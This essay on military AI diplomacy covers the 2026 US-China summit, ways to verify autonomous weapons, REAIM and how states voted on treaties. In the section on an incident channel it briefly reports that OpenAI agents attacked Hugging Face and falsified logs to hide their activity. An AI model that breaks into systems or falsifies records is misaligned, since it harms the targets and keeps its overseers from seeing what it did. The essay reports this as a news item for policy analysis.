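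The September 2026 summit between the United States and China in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. In mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

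US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of talks there. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the meeting included the agreement.

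Bessent's wording also leaves a large loophole. In the same interview, he limited the ban on autonomy to "major military actions", then said the agreement meant that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). A general who approves an offensive and then sends out a thousand drones that choose their own targets would comply with the second description but not the first. Seven weeks earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, so the Pentagon presumably does not expect a strict reading.

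### What other states could check

Treaties on nuclear missiles worked partly because missiles are large and hard to replace. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to count missiles and warheads. Counting does not work for software, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a soldier can turn the first into the second with an update. Inspectors who read the code could learn how to jam or deceive the weapon, so few governments would let them. Even with full access, inspectors could not predict everything a large model will do, and the army might be using a different version a week later.

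States could instead check some things without seeing the software's code. They could exchange test methods and results, or invite observers to a trial. To help others check that a weapon in service runs the program that was tested, a government could deposit a digital fingerprint of that program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code but does not reveal it. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of a deployed copy, if the owner let them take that second fingerprint.

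Governments could also reach agreements on legal reviews of weapons. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. Governments usually keep these reviews secret, but they could disclose their procedures and confirm that a review took place. They would also have to agree which software changes require a new review. Ukrainian developers who retrain a model within a week cannot wait months for a legal review, but a change that removes the need for a pilot's approval clearly deserves one.

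Governments cannot fully control the evidence their conduct in war leaves behind, such as the drone parts and code that Ukrainian investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike. Examining wreckage is much less informative when the drone has a working radio link, because the wreckage cannot show whether a person approved the attack. Records could show this, which makes the REAIM recommendation on documenting decisions more useful than it looks. But the armed force holds those records and may have good reason not to share them.

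An incident channel requires the least access, since each side reports on its own systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on when to tell the other side, and probably employ technical staff. He suggests that one trigger could be an agent breaking into websites in either country. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July would have tested such a rule, since the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. A channel cannot detect incidents that a government chooses not to report, but when incidents are reported, it could keep the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

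### Whether middle powers should go ahead

Horowitz and Kahn argue that middle powers, which created the REAIM summits, should continue them even if the United States and China take little part. Many armed forces are adopting AI with haphazard policies or none, and regular meetings let them learn from one another's tests and mistakes. The summits also connect diplomats, who tend to focus on restrictions, with officers who want to know how to use AI safely. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take over some of the training and advice that the United States used to organise under its Political Declaration. They accept that this may make a broad consensus less likely, but think waiting for the United States would be a mistake.

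A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to bind the armies that matter most, as happened with the ban on cluster munitions. Supporters of that ban negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2008, and its members destroyed the stockpiles they had declared. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine. Lithuania, which borders Russia's Kaliningrad region, left the treaty in 2025. The most exposed members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could come under similar pressure to leave.

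An army that tests its software thoroughly gets better software, whatever its enemies do, and Horowitz and Kahn's proposal is strongest for measures of this kind. By contrast, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets may leave its members without an advantage that a rival keeps. Middle powers could still use shared standards when they buy military AI. If Britain, France and Spain all demanded the same test results and logs, an American supplier would have a commercial reason to provide them, even if its own government had not signed. The fall from about 60 endorsements to 35 is a problem for this plan, because it means many middle powers also stayed away.

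### How votes compare with weapons in use

The United States, Russia and Israel are both building the weapons and blocking a treaty. Campaigners often suggest that the states blocking a treaty are the ones building the weapons, but this does not hold for every country.

| State | Autonomous weapons resolution, December 2025 | Binding rules, November 2026 | Military AI in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Opposed | Used in targeting |
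| Russia | Against | Opposed | Drones that reportedly choose targets |
| Israel | Against | Opposed | Used in targeting |
| China | Abstained | Open to them | No confirmed use |
| Turkey | Abstained | Preferred a non-binding agreement | Exported drones, with disputed autonomy |
| Ukraine | Neither opposed nor abstained | Open to them | AI-guided drones in service |

The November positions come mostly from press accounts and are imprecise. Antena 3, for example, says European and NATO states in general support, or are ready to support, a new protocol, but it also names Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the opponents of binding law.

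Ukraine is the clearest exception. It has more reason than almost any other state to want autonomous drones, and has reportedly tested some, but it was open to a protocol. It may believe a treaty would still permit the weapons it needs, or want to keep the goodwill of the European governments that supply it. Burundi, one of the world's poorest countries, voted no although it has no known part in the competition.

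China has expressed openness to a ban, but its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks described the weapons in question as ones that nobody can switch off once they start and that expand their own abilities through learning. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it without giving up anything its army is likely to buy. China also risks little by sounding flexible while Russia blocks the negotiations.

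A state's votes on autonomous weapons are a poor guide to whether it is competing in military AI, because votes change faster than weapons programmes. In the disarmament committee in 2023, India voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, Israel abstained, and the United States did neither, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. By December 2025, the United States and Israel were both opposed, while India neither opposed nor abstained. Seven months earlier, India had begun using AI in war, with AI-assisted targeting against Pakistan.
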